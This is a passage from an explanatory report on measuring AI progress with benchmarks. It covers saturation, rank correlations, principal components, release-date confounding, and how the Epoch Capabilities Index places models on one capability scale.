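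A trend line can still work when the index is high, because the index compares models at one date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found the top ten models within about 0.2 capability units of each other, while the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year. On a benchmark with 400 tasks and a slope of 1, a gap of 0.2 units would be the difference between 50% and 55%, and the default index would be about 0.90. A year's progress would raise a score from 50% to 63%. The benchmark would rank the current leaders poorly, but scores near 50% are in the best part of its range for measuring progress.

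### When to transform, replace or drop a series

The following limits apply to scores measured as a share of the usable range between the floor and ceiling. They are rules of thumb, although the simulations in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also use only scores between 5% and 95%.

| State of the series | What to do |
|---|---|
| Between 20% and 80% | Convert to logits and compare |
| 5% to 20%, or 80% to 95% | Convert to logits with error bars, and repeat with the lowest and highest plausible ceilings |
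| Below 5% or above 95% | End the line there and treat the scores as limits on capability |
| Level for a year or more in the middle of the range | Keep it, and check for a hidden ceiling |
| Verdict changes with the assumed ceiling | Drop it from comparisons of pace |

When a benchmark saturates, an analyst should drop the saturated stretch and keep the earlier scores. The fastest-improving fields saturate their benchmarks first, so removing those benchmarks entirely would lose some of the steepest climbs and make the fields look more alike than they are. The analyst should set the same score limits for every kind of work before comparing rates.

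**Work on a replacement needs to start before the old benchmark saturates.** Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years, which leaves little time to build a successor. Evaluators need to run several models on both benchmarks while the models' scores on the old one still differ, because models that all score 98% on it provide almost no information about how the two benchmarks are related. The new benchmark's difficulty will be uncertain at first, and if nearly all its scores are close to zero, the fitted curve tends to overestimate that difficulty.

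**It is worth recording what the old benchmark established.** Akhtar and colleagues advise designers to set criteria at the start for revising or retiring a benchmark, and they note that saturation is good news if the test was valid. According to Epoch AI, saturating OSWorld would mean that a model can do simple, realistic tasks on Linux with popular open-source programs. That remains useful to know about later models, even though their OSWorld scores can no longer show how fast they are improving.

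## Whether the benchmarks rank models in the same order

Analysts test for a common ranking by correlating model rankings on each pair of benchmarks, or by looking for a single score that reproduces most of the differences between models across all the benchmarks. Both methods show strong agreement among AI benchmarks. Analysts disagree mainly about how much of this agreement would remain among models of the same age.

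### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The analyst ranks the models on each benchmark, takes the difference d between each model's two ranks, and calculates

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and there are no ties. In this invented example, models E and F are a year older than the others:

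| Model | Software repair | Rank | Desktop use | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74% | 1 | 47% | 3 | 4 |
| B | 70% | 2 | 58% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 66% | 3 | 43% | 4 | 1 |
| D | 61% | 4 | 52% | 2 | 4 |
| E (older) | 33% | 5 | 20% | 5 | 0 |
| F (older) | 24% | 6 | 12% | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ is 1 − 60/210, or 0.71. This high correlation depends entirely on the two older models at the bottom of both lists. For the four newer models alone, ρ is 1 − 60/60, or 0, so their repair scores don't help predict their order on desktop use.

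Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation for every pair among 15 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. It used ranks because scores level off near the ceiling, which makes the relationship between two benchmarks curved. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.79 put a random pair of models in the same order about 80% of the time, compared with about 75% for a correlation of 0.68. Benchmarks in different categories therefore agree almost as often as benchmarks in the same category.

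The four categories were maths, coding, reasoning and "other". Browsing, desktop use and paid work had no separate categories, so 0.68 is not an estimate of how well coding scores predict desktop scores. Some pairs of benchmarks may have had only five models in common, the minimum Epoch AI allowed. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median of 105 pairs is less affected by chance than the correlation for any single pair, but many of the pairs share the same models, so the errors don't fully average out.

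### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis summarises many benchmarks at once. It works as follows:

1. Convert each benchmark's scores to standard units, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Each of the K benchmarks then has a variance of 1, and the total variance is K.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of benchmarks.
3. Find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models, with weights whose squares add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. Its variance is the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations, λ₁, and its share of the total is λ₁/K.
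4. Find the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. This is the second component, and so on.
5. Repeat the analysis on random data of the same size, and keep only the components that are larger than the random ones. This last step is called parallel analysis.

Suppose software repair and terminal work have a correlation of 0.8, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with desktop use. The components are then:

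| Component | Repair weight | Terminal weight | Desktop weight | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 73.7% |
| Second | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.86 | 19.6% |
| Third | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 6.7% |

The first component gives every benchmark a positive weight, so models that do well across the benchmarks score high on it. When a component like this accounts for much of the variation in scores, researchers call it a general factor. The second component separates models that are relatively good at coding from models that are relatively good at desktop use.

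The size of the first component is largely the average correlation in another form. If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first component's share would be

(1 + (K − 1)r)/K

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a July 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, in which 12 benchmarks had an average rank correlation of 0.79. If every pair of benchmarks had that correlation, the first principal component would explain 81% of the variance, and it actually explained 79.4%. A large first component is therefore not independent evidence that the correlations are high, and anything that inflates the correlations will inflate the component too.

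*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. These scores came from Artificial Analysis as well, so the two results draw on overlapping data.

### The second component and the Claude models

In Burnham's analysis for Epoch AI, the first component explained about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, including 0.30 for the science test GPQA Diamond and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.73 across 15 benchmarks would mean the first component explained about three-quarters of the variance. Burnham's data covered more benchmarks and had many gaps, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

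Parallel analysis put the second component on the borderline of significance. Its largest weights were:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Desktop use | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Desktop use | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level maths | −0.26 |
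| VPCT | Predicting physical events from images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

Burnham first read this component as being good at agent tasks but bad at vision and perhaps maths. A colleague recognised it as a description of Claude. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. Two models with the same general capability could therefore differ at desktop use depending on who made them.

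Missing scores complicate this result. Burnham kept models with at least eight scores and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, giving closer ones more weight. This method assumes that models with similar results on some benchmarks will have similar results on the others, which is partly what the analysis is meant to test, so it could make the general factor look stronger than it is. It could also exaggerate the Claude pattern, because the models most similar to one Claude model are often other Claude models, and a missing OSWorld score would then be estimated mostly from their scores.

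A larger study also found a second component, but with a different mix of tasks. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 23.3% of the possible scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They hid some of these scores and tried to predict them from the rest. The predictions were best with two components, and adding more made them worse.

All 133 benchmarks had weights of the same sign on the first component. The second component separated coding and work with long documents from web research and competition maths. Four of the five models at the coding end were older Claude models. The five benchmarks at the other end included BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp.

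Both analyses put older Claude models at one extreme, but Burnham's associates them with desktop and office tasks, while the larger study associates them with coding as opposed to web research. If agent work were a single, separate ability, browsing should have been on the same side as the other agent tasks. The results fit better with each company's models having particular strengths.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also report that two components explain more than 90% of the variance in tables without missing scores. But those tables are small. The one with the most benchmarks has 13 benchmarks and six models, which can produce at most five components. The paper's predictions for new models are stronger evidence. It predicts scores for 27 models using only data from before each model's release and five of the model's own scores, with a median error of 4.83 points. That is accurate enough to estimate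 roughly where a model stands, but the leading models' scores on a benchmark often differ by less.

### Confounding by release date

Newer models are better at nearly everything, so two unrelated skills can correlate because both improved over time. Release date is then a confounder, a third variable that produces a correlation between the other two. Similarly, taller schoolchildren tend to have larger vocabularies because they are older.

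Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates can raise the correlations it finds between benchmarks. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any benchmark would put those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so release dates have less effect on its correlations with other benchmarks.

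A partial correlation removes the part of the agreement that goes with release date. It measures whether a model that is better at coding than expected for its date is also better at desktop use than expected for its date. For benchmarks A and B and release date T, the formula is

r(AB, given T) = (r_AB − r_AT × r_BT)/√((1 − r_AT²)(1 − r_BT²))

Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.73, Epoch AI's median, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with release date. The partial correlation is

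(0.73 − 0.8 × 0.8)/(1 − 0.8²) = 0.09/0.36 = 0.25

The 0.8 is only an illustration, not an Epoch AI estimate, and the result is very sensitive to it:

| Each benchmark's correlation with date | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 0.03 |

Correlations of 0.7 to 0.85 between release date and benchmark score are realistic for data covering several years. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance on five benchmarks, which corresponds to correlations of 0.69 to 0.85. A median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks could therefore be consistent with anything from moderate agreement to almost none among models of the same age.

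Adjusting for release date can also remove too much. If a single shared ability rose steadily and lifted every score, it would be closely correlated with release date, and the adjustment would remove most of its effect. A partial correlation of 0.25 would therefore not show that the rest of the 0.73 was spurious. The partial correlation is the right figure for someone choosing between current models, because it compares models released around the same time.

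Studies that adjusted their data for release date still found a general factor, but a smaller one. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed what was left. For 19 models, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between the five benchmarks stayed positive, with an average of 0.71. The five benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU), school maths (GSM8K), competition maths (MATH), short programming problems (HumanEval) and science (GPQA Diamond), and none of them is an agent benchmark.

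Zhu's data are more relevant to the question because four of the 12 benchmarks are meant to represent paid or agentic work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and two tests of tool use in customer service and banking. Artificial Analysis runs every model in the same harness. Zhu's analysis covers the 96 configurations, each one model at one effort setting, that have scores on all 12 benchmarks.

Zhu used factor analysis, which is similar to principal component analysis but analyzes only the variance that the benchmarks share. Adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share of this variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points is uncertain (95% interval −5.3 to 32.7), and it grew to 24.1 points when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model. Under a rule Zhu set in advance, the adjusted data still had only one factor, and the four work benchmarks did not form a separate one.

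In Zhu's prediction test, release timing and model scale explained 46% of the variance in scores on the four work benchmarks. A general index, the simple average of a model's other scores, explained 77%, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors' advantage over the average was small, and it reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees. Similar tests gave the average some help because Zhu withheld the work benchmarks one at a time, so Terminal-Bench scores, for example, could help predict GDPval scores.

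Model size can also be a confounder. When Kearns adjusted scores on 19 language tasks for each model's parameter count, the average rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Comparing only models from the same month is therefore not enough if the list includes both flagship models and small, cheap ones, because the flagships would tend to rank higher even on benchmarks that test unrelated skills.

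### Whether the general factor has weakened

Krakauer argues that the general factor grew stronger until early 2024 and then weakened as developers began to specialise. The evidence comes from repeating the analysis separately for four periods, using MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
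| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% coincides with the arrival of models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1, which reason at length before answering, but four models are too few to establish a real decline. If four benchmarks were completely unrelated, random scores for four models would still give a first component with a share of about 60% on average, close to the observed 64%. Four models from a population with a strong general factor could also produce 64% by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis is impossible for this period and treats the result as descriptive.

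The eight models of the second period give much better evidence of a general factor. Random scores for eight models would give a share above 61% only 5% of the time, and the observed share was 92%. The 92% and the third period's 80% therefore both reflect real patterns, but with so few models the fall between them could be partly chance.

Krakauer argues that release date can't explain this smaller fall, because the models within a period are only months apart. But the second period lasted 13 months and the third only six, and a longer period contains more progress, which raises the correlations. Scores were also higher in the third period, and small errors affect the order of the models more as benchmarks approach their ceilings. Specialisation is plausible, but a convincing test would need periods of equal length, more models and benchmarks that are far from saturation.

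Correlations across only a few models have been misleading in other research. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for agents, found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety measures across seven models, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Another correlation fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20.

### Models of similar age

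The clearest disagreement is between older exam-style tests and agent benchmarks. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) gathered published scores for 12 models, mostly from 2025, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2 and GLM-4.5. The general benchmarks covered knowledge, maths and short programming problems. The agent benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and two customer-service tests. The correlations between the two groups were weak and mostly negative.

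Six models with MMLU scores between 86% and 88% differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5 scored below 80% on GSM8K, a maths test, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2 both scored above 92%, but all three did about equally well on SWE-bench Verified.

Several features of the comparison would weaken the correlations even if general ability mattered a great deal:

- Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MMLU and GSM8K, compared with a range of about 20% to over 60% on SWE-bench Verified. With so little variation in the general scores, there was not much for them to predict.
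- The general scores came from base models, before the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools. The agent scores came from the finished models, so differences in that training could change the order.
- Some scores were missing, so each correlation used at most 12 models and often fewer.

The result shows that a base model's exam scores are a poor way to choose between recent agents, but not that agent benchmarks disagree with each other. Qin and colleagues noticed that a few models, such as GLM-4.5, did well on all the agent benchmarks.

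*AgentVQA* (2026) found a similar contrast among more recent models. It tests the visual understanding that agents need. Its rankings correlated only moderately with two general tests, the visual reasoning test MMMU-Pro (0.67) and GPQA Diamond (0.59), and less with ChartQA-Pro, which asks questions about charts (0.44). But its spatial planning tasks correlated at 0.895 with an interactive benchmark of physical tasks, across 12 models. The general tests used samples of only 150 to 250 questions, so chance error probably lowered those correlations somewhat.

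Chance error becomes a bigger problem as the models get closer together. The observed correlation is roughly

true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

where a benchmark's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between models. Suppose the true scores of a group of recent models have a standard deviation of 5 points, and each measured score has a separate chance error of 4 points, which is about right for 150 tasks. The reliability is 25/(25 + 16), or 0.61. Two such benchmarks would show a correlation of only 0.61 even if their true rankings were identical. If the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the figure would be 0.96.

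Restricting the comparison to recent models therefore removes one bias and introduces another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) addresses part of the second by estimating the probability that one model is really better than another, instead of treating a difference in rank as evidence. It also separates the model's contribution from those of the benchmark and the harness.

Zhu recommends comparing models released within one narrow window, but such a window might contain only eight frontier models. The standard error of a rank correlation near zero is then about 1/√7, or 0.38. An analyst can reduce it by calculating the correlation in each of several windows and averaging the results. With four windows of eight different models each, the standard error falls to about 0.19, and every comparison is still between models from the same window. Repeating the calculation without each company's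 models in turn is also worthwhile, since five Claude models are not five independent cases.

None of these studies tested the same group of similar models on all four kinds of task: software repair, web research, desktop use and paid work. Zhu's comes closest, with terminal tasks and GDPval but no browsing or desktop benchmark. Its results support using a general index to predict scores on some kinds of paid work. Burnham's second component is a reason to be more cautious about using one to predict scores on desktop use.

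### One shared ability or training for everything

Burnham describes two possible reasons for a general factor. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each takes its own work. Scores would still rise together in that world, because customers want models that can do many things and developers train for all of them at once.

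Progress in AI has looked narrow in some periods and general in others. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict text from the web and soon outperformed specialised systems on many language tasks.

High correlations don't show which of the two explanations is right, even after adjusting for release date. A developer with more money and better training data could be ahead of its contemporaries in every skill, even if each skill needed separate training. Burnham sees the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and without a similar investment in maths, its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths. Developers' heavy spending on training tasks for particular industries also suggests a contingent world, but it would make sense too if training in one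 industry improved performance in others.

Krakauer notes that psychologists have argued about whether human intelligence is a single ability since 1904, when Charles Spearman found that people's scores on different mental tests were positively correlated. The first component of such scores typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance. An intermediate possibility is that each test draws on many small abilities, some of which other tests share. Agent benchmarks overlap in this way, since OSWorld and SWE-bench both reward writing code.

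The two explanations make different predictions about what happens when training is uneven:

| Observation | One shared ability | Separate training |
|---|---|---|
| A developer adds training on desktop tasks only | Web research and coding improve as well | Little improves except desktop use |
| Evaluators test a skill that no developer trained for | Models rank much as they do on the general factor | The ranking has little relation to the general factor |
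| A developer neglects one skill for several releases | Scores on it keep rising | Scores on it level off |

The first test would be the most informative because it changes the cause directly. A developer could train two copies of a model, giving only one of them extra desktop tasks, and compare them on everything else. The extra tasks would have to exclude any that an agent can solve with a script, or the comparison would mostly measure the effect of coding practice. Outsiders can rarely run this experiment on frontier models.

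Burnham proposes a version of the second test, using an unusual benchmark that hasn't leaked into training data. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for those models. Writing new tasks after a model's release rules out memorised answers, but the developer may still have trained the model on similar work.

Evaluators could also give all models the same practice on a kind of task before testing them on it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite research linking a second component like theirs to how much a model had trained on the kind of task being tested. If the rankings agreed more closely after equal practice, much of the earlier disagreement must have come from differences in preparation. That would be evidence for a shared underlying ability, although models from larger developers might still learn faster from the practice in every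 field.

The answer matters most for work that has no benchmark yet. If the benchmarks reflect one shared ability, progress on coding would be a reason to expect progress on that work too. If the gains come from separate training, Burnham expects capabilities to keep improving broadly only while developers can afford to train for each one, and work that nobody pays to train models for could lag for years.

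## Placing all benchmarks on one capability scale

To compare the pace of progress in coding, browsing, desktop use and paid work, an analyst needs each benchmark's slope as well as its scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the slopes by fitting many benchmarks at once with its formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

On a latent capability scale, each model has one capability, C, that applies to every benchmark, and each benchmark has its own difficulty, D, and slope, α.

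The data are 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. The fit estimates 255 numbers from these scores: a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on large values keeps estimates based on few scores from becoming extreme.

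The fit uses no release dates or training details, so it doesn't assume that capability rises over time. It also doesn't adjust for differences between harnesses. Some scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, which use consistent set-ups, but others come from sources that mix harnesses. A model tested in an unusually good harness will look more capable than it is.

### Why the benchmarks need models in common

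Suppose an old model, A, scores 70% on an easy benchmark, and a new model, B, scores 70% on a hard one. If neither has taken the other's test, these scores can't show how far apart the two models are. A third model that has taken both tests supplies the link. Say it scores 95% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one, and both tests have a slope of 1:

1. The logit of 95% is 2.94, so the linking model is 2.94 units above the difficulty of the easy test.
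2. The logit of 20% is −1.39, so it is 1.39 units below the difficulty of the hard test.
3. The hard test is therefore 4.33 units more difficult than the easy one.
4. A and B are each 0.85 units above the difficulty of their own test, so B is 4.33 units more capable than A.

The comparison depends on one model. If its developer had trained it for the easy test, and it would otherwise have scored 88%, the true gap between A and B would be about 3.4 units. The error would be almost one unit, or more than a year and a half of frontier progress at the paper's estimate of 0.55 units a year. Such errors partly cancel out with many linking models, so the researchers dropped any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

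The fit also depends on which models have scores on more than one benchmark, because those models link the benchmarks together. If most of the models with both coding and desktop scores were Claude models, and Claude models were unusually good at desktop use, the fit would make desktop benchmarks look easier than they are for other models.

### From the fitted scale to the ECI

A prediction depends on C and D only through their difference, so adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged. Doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty also leaves them unchanged. The researchers therefore fix the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

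The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same method to data that Epoch AI keeps updating, but sets its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. The paper puts those two models 0.84 units apart, so one of its units is about 24 ECI points, and progress of 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points a year. The zero is arbitrary, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more capable than one at 130. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the data, funded the paper and contributed two of its five authors, but Epoch AI describes the index as its own independent product.

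In November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it fits the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says one reason was to get better-justified uncertainty estimates. The older version found a single best value for each quantity it estimated. The new one calculates how probable different values are, then reports the average with a 90% interval. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, and it includes an AI model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

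The ranges allow direct comparisons between models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. For models stronger than GPT-4, the new method moved scores by only about one point on average. The two highest scores in that issue are 174, for Claude Fable 5.2, and 169, for Astra.

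### Predicting a score on a test the model hasn't taken

Epoch AI gives the parameters of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08 per ECI point, while ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Suppose a new model scores 59% on WeirdML and has not taken ARC-AGI:

1. The logit of 59% is 0.364.
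2. Dividing by WeirdML's slope gives 0.364/0.08 = 4.55, so the model's capability is 4.55 points above 145.4, or about 150.
3. Multiplying by ARC-AGI's slope gives 4.55 × 0.21 = 0.955.
4. A logit of 0.955 corresponds to a score of 72%, which is the prediction.

The slopes also determine how much an error in one score changes the prediction for another. If the WeirdML score could be five points too high or too low, the prediction for ARC-AGI ranges from about 60% to 82%. An ARC-AGI score of 72%, give or take five points, predicts a WeirdML score of 57% to 61%. The steeper benchmark is therefore the better basis for a prediction when the model's capability is near that benchmark's difficulty. A real fit chooses the capability that best matches all the model's scores.

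### How well one number fits

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares its predictions with the actual scores using R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

These figures are high, but they leave sizeable errors. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical gap between a predicted and an actual score is about 11 points with an R² of 0.71 and about 9 with an R² of 0.81. The predicted scores were also used to fit the scale, so predictions for a test that a model hasn't taken would usually be less accurate. The data also cover several years of rapid progress, which makes a high R² easier to achieve, just as differences in release date inflate rank correlations.

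Two benchmarks fit the scale poorly. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the fit predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash lower. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and less on images than Google DeepMind does. The pattern resembles the second principal component that Burnham found, but the two analyses use much the same data, so neither is independent confirmation of the other.

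### Using the gaps to test one family

A residual is the gap between an actual and a predicted score. Residuals can show whether one family of benchmarks departs from the rest, provided the estimate of general capability excludes that family's scores. Otherwise, a model that is unusually good at desktop use gets a higher estimate of general capability, which raises its predicted desktop scores, and the residuals understate the departure.

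In this invented example, an analyst estimates the general capability of five successive models from their coding, browsing and paid-work scores. The last two columns show how many percentage points each desktop score is above or below a predicted score.

| Model | General capability | Desktop score | Residual, curve from models 1–3 | Residual, curve from all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 28% | +1 | −2 |
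| 2 | 145 | 36% | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | 150 | 51% | +1 | +5 |
| 4 | 155 | 55% | −7 | +1 |
| 5 | 160 | 60% | −13 | −3 |

A curve fitted to the first three models' scores gives the desktop benchmark a slope of about 0.10 and a difficulty of about 150. It predicts 73% for model 5, but model 5 scored 60%, which the curve predicts for a model with a capability of 154. Desktop use has fallen about six points behind model 5's overall capability.

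Fitting the curve to all five models hides most of this. The slope falls to 0.07, and no residual is larger than five points. On a benchmark with 108 tasks, the size of OSWorld 2.0, each score would have a standard error of four to five points, so none of the remaining gaps would stand out from the noise. An analyst looking for a change in relative pace should therefore fit the curve to earlier models and use it to predict later ones. The prediction also has its own error, which adds to the error in the new score.

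When scores depart from the curve, comparing developers helps to explain why. If Claude models are above the curve and Gemini models below it at every date, the companies have probably specialised. If every developer's models fall further below the curve over time, progress on that kind of work is probably lagging. A change in the benchmark or its harness could produce the same pattern, so both have to stay fixed.

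### Why a good fit doesn't show a common pace

One number can predict desktop scores perfectly even if desktop ability grows at half the rate of everything else. Suppose desktop ability is

B = b + gC

where C is general capability and g is the relative pace, so g = 0.5 means half as fast. The desktop score depends on B and on the benchmark's true slope β and true difficulty E:

score = σ(β(B − E))

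Replacing B with b + gC gives

score = σ(βg(C − (E − b)/g))

This has the same form as the original formula, with α = βg and D = (E − b)/g, so the fit treats the slow growth as a shallow slope and leaves no residuals. From the scores alone, a field with slow growth looks the same as one whose benchmark has tasks of widely varying difficulty.

In the earlier example, a coding benchmark had a slope of 3, a desktop benchmark had a slope of 1, and capability grew equally fast in both. The scores would be the same if both benchmarks had a slope of 3 and desktop capability grew a third as fast as coding capability. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst needs to measure how much the tasks vary in difficulty without relying on the models' scores.

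Residuals can still show a change in g, as in the table, or a difference between developers, but not a constant difference in pace.

#### Epoch AI's indices for separate domains

Epoch AI publishes separate indices for software engineering (SWE-ECI), mathematics and cybersecurity, but not for browsing, desktop use or paid work in general. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the software and mathematics indices take each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, and only the models' capabilities are re-estimated, using scores from that domain. A model needs scores on at least two benchmarks in the domain to be included. The cybersecurity index uses 34 extra benchmarks and starts from a separate joint fit, because the general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests.

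The long-run growth rates of these indices can't show whether the domains are improving at the same pace, because Epoch AI says explicitly that its method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general ECI. If software capability had grown half as fast as general capability, the general fit would have given software benchmarks half the slope, and reusing those slopes in the software index would make it rise at the general pace.

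Researchers can also build an index from one subject's questions without using the general fit. Epoch AI has done this for maths, using question-by-question results from tests including FrontierMath and MATH Level 5. Such an index can show whether maths progress has sped up, but its units don't necessarily match those of a coding index built the same way.

The domain indices are still useful for comparing models at one date, because they express residuals in ECI points. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these scores from before the change of method:

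| Model | General ECI | SWE-ECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 | −2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 | +3 |

Astra scored 170 on the maths index, four points above its general score and six above its software score. Which of the two models ranks higher therefore depends on whether they are compared on general capability or software. A two-point shortfall is weak evidence by itself. In Epoch AI's table, Claude Opus 5 has a general score of 161.6, with a 90% interval from 158.9 to 164.7, and a domain index uses fewer benchmarks.

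### Whether equal intervals mean equal progress

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this, arguing that the size of the intervals comes from the assumed curve, much as the spacing of IQ scores comes from the decision to fit them to a bell curve. Other curves fit benchmark scores about equally well and would space the models differently.

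Switching every benchmark to a different but reasonable curve would probably leave the overall results much the same because, according to the essay, ECI values have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order. Individual gaps between models could still change noticeably.

A more serious difficulty is that the method assumes every benchmark follows the same curve, only shifted or stretched. If progress slowed while designers produced tests whose tasks were closer together in difficulty, scores on those tests would still climb quickly, and the slowdown could be hard to see. The fit can distinguish slower progress from steeper benchmarks only because it assumes a common shape. If each benchmark can have its own shape, the scores determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

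Some data support this concern. The essay finds that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. Better models may have arrived alongside better tests, so the difference doesn't prove that the scale is distorted, but it makes comparisons across the 2024 boundary less secure. One check is to estimate each model's capability only from benchmarks that existed before its release, although the newest models would then have few informative scores.

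*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that a capability value of 3 has no clear meaning by itself, but argues that several uses of the scale don't require it to have one. For example, changing the units of capability doesn't affect the prediction of a missing score, as long as the difficulties and slopes change to match.

Comparisons of pace depend more on how the scale is spaced, some more than others. Suppose an analyst validly places coding and desktop ability on one scale, then learns that each point above 150 should count double. If both abilities had risen within the range from 150 to 160, both growth rates would double and their ratio would stay the same. If coding had risen from 150 to 160 while desktop use rose from 140 to 150, only coding's rate would double, so the two rates would no longer be equal. It is therefore safest to compare the pace of two fields over the same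 part of the scale, even if they passed through it at different dates.

### Which benchmarks have the most influence

The fit treats each benchmark's overall score as one observation, regardless of how many questions the benchmark contains. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves therefore roughly doubles its weight, even though the tasks and answers haven't changed. Suppose a model's coding score implies a capability of 150, its desktop score implies 160, and the two benchmarks have equal influence. The joint estimate is about 155, but splitting the coding benchmark in two lowers it to about 153.

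Fitting the results of individual questions would solve this, and the paper suggests it as a next step, but many benchmarks don't publish those results. Until they do, an analyst can give half weight to each half of a split benchmark, and to each of two editions of Terminal-Bench that share most of their tasks.

The researchers think they have somewhat overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which most models score near zero. This error carries over to the models' capability estimates. If a benchmark's difficulty is five points too high, a score of 10% on it implies a capability five points too high. The model's scores on other benchmarks reduce this error, and later models correct it when they score in the middle of the benchmark's range. The most recent part of an ECI chart is therefore the most likely to change.

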